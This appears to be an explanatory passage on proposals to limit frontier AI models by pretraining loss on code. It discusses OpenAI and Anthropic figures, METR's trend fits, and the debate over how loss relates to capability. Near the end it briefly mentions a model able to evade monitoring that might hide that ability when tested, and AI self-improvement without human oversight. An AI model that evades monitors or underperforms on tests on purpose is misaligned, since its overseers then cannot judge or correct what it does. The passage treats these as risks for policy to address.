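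Nobody had known which capabilities would appear at a loss of 0.76, and Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that no one on Earth had predicted this for any level of loss. Anyone choosing a loss limit for safety would likewise not know which capabilities it would prevent. A limit of 0.70 would be precise, but there is no evidence that a model at 0.71, which the limit would allow, is safe.

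### How much 0.15 nats can mean

The loss fell by only 0.15 nats from GPT-4 to the model that made the mathematical breakthroughs, which means the later model gave the correct token about 16% more probability on average. The improvement is unlikely to be even across tokens, because much of a program consists of closing brackets, repeated names and standard phrases, which any strong model predicts almost perfectly.

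Suppose two models do equally well on 95% of tokens. On the other 5%, the older model gives the right token a probability of 4% and the newer one gives it 80%. The average loss then falls by

0.05 × ln(0.80 / 0.04) = 0.15.

In this invented example, the whole difference comes from one token in 20, where the older model is nearly always wrong and the newer one is usually right. If those tokens are where a programmer has to work out what the program needs, the newer model can write programs that the older one can't.

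The same 0.15 nats can also correspond to very different amounts of compute, depending on how much of the loss on OpenAI's code is irreducible. The published figures don't show the irreducible loss, but it must be below 0.68 if models can reach the range OpenAI expects next. The table assumes that reducible loss falls as C^(−0.155), as in the compute-only Chinchilla formula, which was fitted to other text.

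| Assumed floor | Reducible loss, GPT-4 | Reducible loss, model at 0.76 | Increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 3-fold |
| 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 6-fold |
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 19-fold |
| 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 71-fold |
| 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 260-fold |

OpenAI's figures are for code, so they can't be compared with losses on other text. For example, the gap of 0.14 nats or more between an eight-billion-parameter model and a trillion-parameter one is for ordinary written text, which is harder to predict than code.

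Even on the same text, loss per token depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Two models that predict a file equally well have different losses per token if one splits the file into fewer tokens. With 10% fewer tokens, a loss of 0.90 becomes 1.00, a bigger change than from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead of tokens would remove the problem.

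Anthropic also measures loss on its own code. Its figures and OpenAI's can therefore be compared only by how fast they fall, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports. A common limit would require a shared test that none of the companies had trained on. Without one, each company could only set a limit using its own measure of loss.

### The steep fall in 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, of METR, fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's results for its released models. In their fit, the loss fell by 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. The size of the change depends on the method of fitting, and METR now estimates that the decline became four to ten times faster, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A developer would take five or six months to reduce its loss from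 0.76 nats to between 0.68 and 0.70 at the newer pace, and around three years at the older one.

The slow period was uneven, though. GPT-4 came out a year after GPT-3.5, by the dates in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and its loss was 0.08 nats lower, which is half the 2026 pace. But Mowshowitz points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years later. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was an exception, with a loss of 0.876.

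This pattern supports a less dramatic explanation of the steep fall, which gw (2026) proposed in *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, its president, had described a base model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its problems with large training runs, applied the improvements that had piled up in the meantime, and then used computing power that was already available. gw called this the hypothesis to beat, without claiming it was certain.

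If gw is right, the average since GPT-4 is a better guide than either of METR's rates. That average is about 0.04 nats a year, based on a fall of 0.15 nats in about three and a half years. Progress should also slow once the backlog runs out.

According to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before then while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The flat stretch therefore looks like a problem specific to OpenAI, as gw suggested. But delays at OpenAI can't explain a faster fall at Anthropic, so something more general, such as better algorithms or larger budgets, may also have contributed. Raschka wanted to see the same chart plotted against training compute. Without that, outsiders can't tell how much of the fall in OpenAI's loss came from more hardware and how much came from better methods.

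Toby Ord raised the possibility that part of the steep fall could also be an artifact. Mowshowitz doubted it, but noted that OpenAI admits its set of test code is small. Critics also pointed out that developers now train models on more code, which would lower the loss on code more than on other text. Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that this probably matters little, because losses on code, web pages and miscellaneous text were strongly correlated across 19 open-weight models.

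### Equal losses and unequal abilities

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws at OpenAI, now works at Anthropic. His 4 December reply to Pachocki, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), also includes a loss curve that runs from Claude 1, in 2023, to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心, the November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2.

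Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool, partly because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he had three objections to basing a limit on it. One was that developers measure loss before RL, so it doesn't reflect what RL adds.

The table shows OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as oaoage lists them. The last column gives Epoch AI's own scores for the same models, with uncertainty ranges.

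| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 (118–131) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 (140–144) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 (144–149) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 (131–139) |

From GPT-4o to o3, the loss fell by 0.002 nats and the capability score rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but scored below both reasoning models, o1 and o3. The two versions of the index agree closely, and GPT-4.5's range on Epoch AI's version lies entirely below theirs, so the order is unlikely to be an artifact of the scoring. The same pattern appears on a smaller scale among Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

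A longer comparison suggests that a loss limit might have restrained OpenAI very little. Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at 126 and GPT-5.2 at 152, although their losses were nearly the same. If OpenAI had promised in March 2023 not to let its models' loss go below 0.90, it could still have gained most of those 26 points.

The opposite happened in 2026, when loss fell steeply but neither Epoch AI's index nor a similar one from METR showed a matching change of pace. On 5 December, three METR researchers suggested an explanation, which Techkoll summarizes. Models differ both in how well they predict a single token and in how well they use a long sequence of output tokens, for instance to reason step by step. Improvement in either raises test scores. OpenAI's progress may have come mainly from better use of long sequences for a while and then increasingly from better prediction, so its overall progress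 could have been steady throughout. METR published this as a hypothesis, with less review than its reports receive.

The history of OpenAI and Anthropic is consistent with two separate sources of progress. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, noted that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Some people attributed Anthropic's speedup to AI systems helping with the research, but nostalgebraist asked whether it was the gain from large-scale RL, arriving a year later than OpenAI's. If so, each company made a large gain that would mostly not show up in its loss curve.

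### How much a loss limit would slow progress

Ivanov tried to measure how fast models improve when their loss stays the same. The data covered 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with eight billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each model's base version, adjusted it for differences between tokenizers, and fitted

score = a + b × loss + c × release date,

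where the score is on Epoch AI's index. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. The constant c came out at 6.9 points a year, with a 95% range of 4.8 to 9.0. This is the yearly gain among models of equal loss. The best open-weight reasoning models gained 13.3 points a year over a similar period, so progress at a fixed loss was about 52% as fast (35% to 75%).

Under a loss limit, a developer would fall about 6.4 points further behind the trend each year. After two years its models would be 13 points behind, about where uncapped developers' models had been a year earlier. Ivanov concluded that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, but added that halving it might still be worthwhile.

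The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Developers who couldn't lower their loss would put more money and staff into later training, and might improve it faster than before. But some of the gain at fixed loss probably came from distilling stronger closed models, which would improve more slowly if every developer had to obey the limit. Ivanov was also unsure whether results from open models apply to frontier closed models.

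Whether a loss limit works better than a compute limit depends on where progress comes from. Tenobrus, another commenter quoted by Mowshowitz, thought loss was a much better basis for a limit than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seemed to come from getting more out of each operation. A loss limit covers these gains without banning research. But it leaves out RL, which the draft treaty's limit on operations would count.

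### Making a good predictor look worse

Kaplan's second objection was that a developer can shift the measured loss by changing the way it organizes training or the format of the test. Developers have until now wanted low losses, but under a limit, a developer close to it would benefit from a higher measured loss.

Ivanov gives an extreme example. A model that never outputs the letter Z has an infinite loss on any text containing one, but it could still be extremely capable. A milder version would be harder to notice. Suppose a developer trains a model to reserve a share x of its probability for a token that never occurs in real text. All the other probabilities shrink by a factor of 1 − x, which adds

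−ln(1 − x)

to the loss. If x is 14%, the loss rises by 0.15 nats, and a model at 0.76 appears to be no better than GPT-4. Anyone running the model can ignore the extra token and scale the other probabilities back up, which restores the original predictions.

Inspectors could do the same if they could see the model's full output probabilities. Other methods would be harder to undo. For example, a developer could leave any code that resembled the test out of pretraining and add it in a later stage that the rule didn't count. Measuring the loss after all the training might not help, because training a model for conversation often makes it worse at predicting ordinary text.

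An honest developer can still use loss to limit itself. It can estimate a model's loss from smaller runs before training begins, track the loss during training and stop before it falls below the limit. It can't do that with a capability it discovers only when testing the finished model. A loss limit is much weaker as a rule for developers who don't want to obey it.

### More work on reinforcement learning

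The remaining objection was that a loss limit would push developers towards RL, which could be more dangerous than pretraining. Lorica (2026) also notes this incentive in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* and says that RL has its own alignment problems.

A limit on loss could undermine the safety motive for capping predictors if developers compensate with more RL. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token, while RL rewards it for reaching a result, and the small Sokoban networks learned to plan from reward alone. If a rule holds loss at 0.80 and developers respond with ten times as much RL, the base model remains a weaker predictor, but the finished system may be more inclined to pursue goals than it would have been without the rule.

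Lorica reports another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use the time under a limit to find better training methods and then apply them all at once when the limit rose. According to gw, something similar happened by accident at OpenAI in 2026, when two years of delayed research reached its models within months. If loss stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, the people who monitor AI systems might have less time to adapt than if it declined steadily. Pachocki's milestones for monitoring are supposed to prevent this, but they would have to be strict enough to cover a model well beyond the next limit.

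Kaplan wanted developers to track several measures together: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic said it would share data with OpenAI and others. Kaplan's main concern was recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) without human oversight. A company could keep its models' loss constant and still get much closer to that point.

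These measurements are closer to what people fear, but harder to make. Strong models eventually get top scores on any fixed set of tests, and a model that can evade monitoring might also hide that ability when tested. In Kaplan's summary, Pachocki also wanted limits based on loss "and other measurements", so the two proposals differ mainly in how much weight they give loss.

### Predicting scores from loss

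Even without RL, test scores are hard to predict from loss. Models from one family, trained in the same way, tend to do about equally well on multiple-choice tests if their losses are equal, whatever their size. But accuracy also depends on how much probability a model gives to each wrong answer. Suppose an older model gives the right answer to a question a probability of 10% and the most likely wrong answer 5%, while a newer model gives them 20% and 25%. The newer model's loss on the right answer is 0.69 nats lower, but it picks the wrong answer. A forecast of accuracy therefore also has to predict the probabilities of particular wrong answers, which change less regularly as models grow.

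Researchers first tried to get around this by predicting accuracy in two steps. They trained a series of small models, called a ladder, and used them to predict a larger model's loss on the correct answers to a test. They then used a second curve to convert that loss into accuracy.

A small error in predicted loss can produce a large error in the predicted score. Suppose that as loss falls, accuracy on a four-option test rises from 25% to 100% along an S-shaped curve, with four fifths of the rise within a span of 0.2 nats. In the steepest part of the curve, an error of 0.02 nats in the predicted loss changes the predicted score by about eight points. Near either end, the same error barely changes the score.

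By December 2025, researchers had found that they could often do better by leaving out loss altogether. For a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, the negative logarithm of accuracy falls roughly as a power of compute:

−ln(accuracy) = A / C^α.

If ten times the compute reduces the left side of the formula by 30%, a model that scored 50% will score about 62%. The method worked for models with up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion training tokens, and it forecast the results of larger models better than the two-step method did. The method still assumes that the developer keeps the same recipe. RL can change the accuracy without changing the pretraining compute, and the formula, like a loss limit, doesn't account for that change.

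Converting loss to capability is uncertain at the frontier, as OpenAI's figures show. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the loss fell by 0.08 nats and Epoch AI's index rose by 7 points, or 0.9 points for every 0.01 nats. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, neither of which writes out long reasoning, the loss fell by 0.028 nats and the index rose by 9 points, or 3.2 points for every 0.01 nats. Each further reduction in loss may reflect a more important improvement, as Hubinger and colleagues expected in 2023. But the older models' index scores are uncertain by ten points or more, and the later stages of training also improved between releases, so two comparisons can't establish a trend.

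At those two rates, a gap of 0.1 nats on OpenAI's code would correspond to between 9 and 32 points. Epoch AI's frontier trend, which Ivanov gives as 16.6 points a year, would make that six or seven months to nearly two years of progress. Differences in later training can add or remove another 20 points. A developer comparing two of its own base models, with the same later training planned for both, can be fairly confident that the one with the lower loss will be more capable, but can't tell from the loss alone how much more capable it will be.

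The loss gaps calculated for the other ceilings are even harder to convert, because they refer to ordinary text. If OpenAI published its models' losses on a public collection of recent web pages as well as on its own code, outsiders could work out how the two scales correspond. Ivanov found that losses on different kinds of text move together, which suggests that this would work reasonably well.
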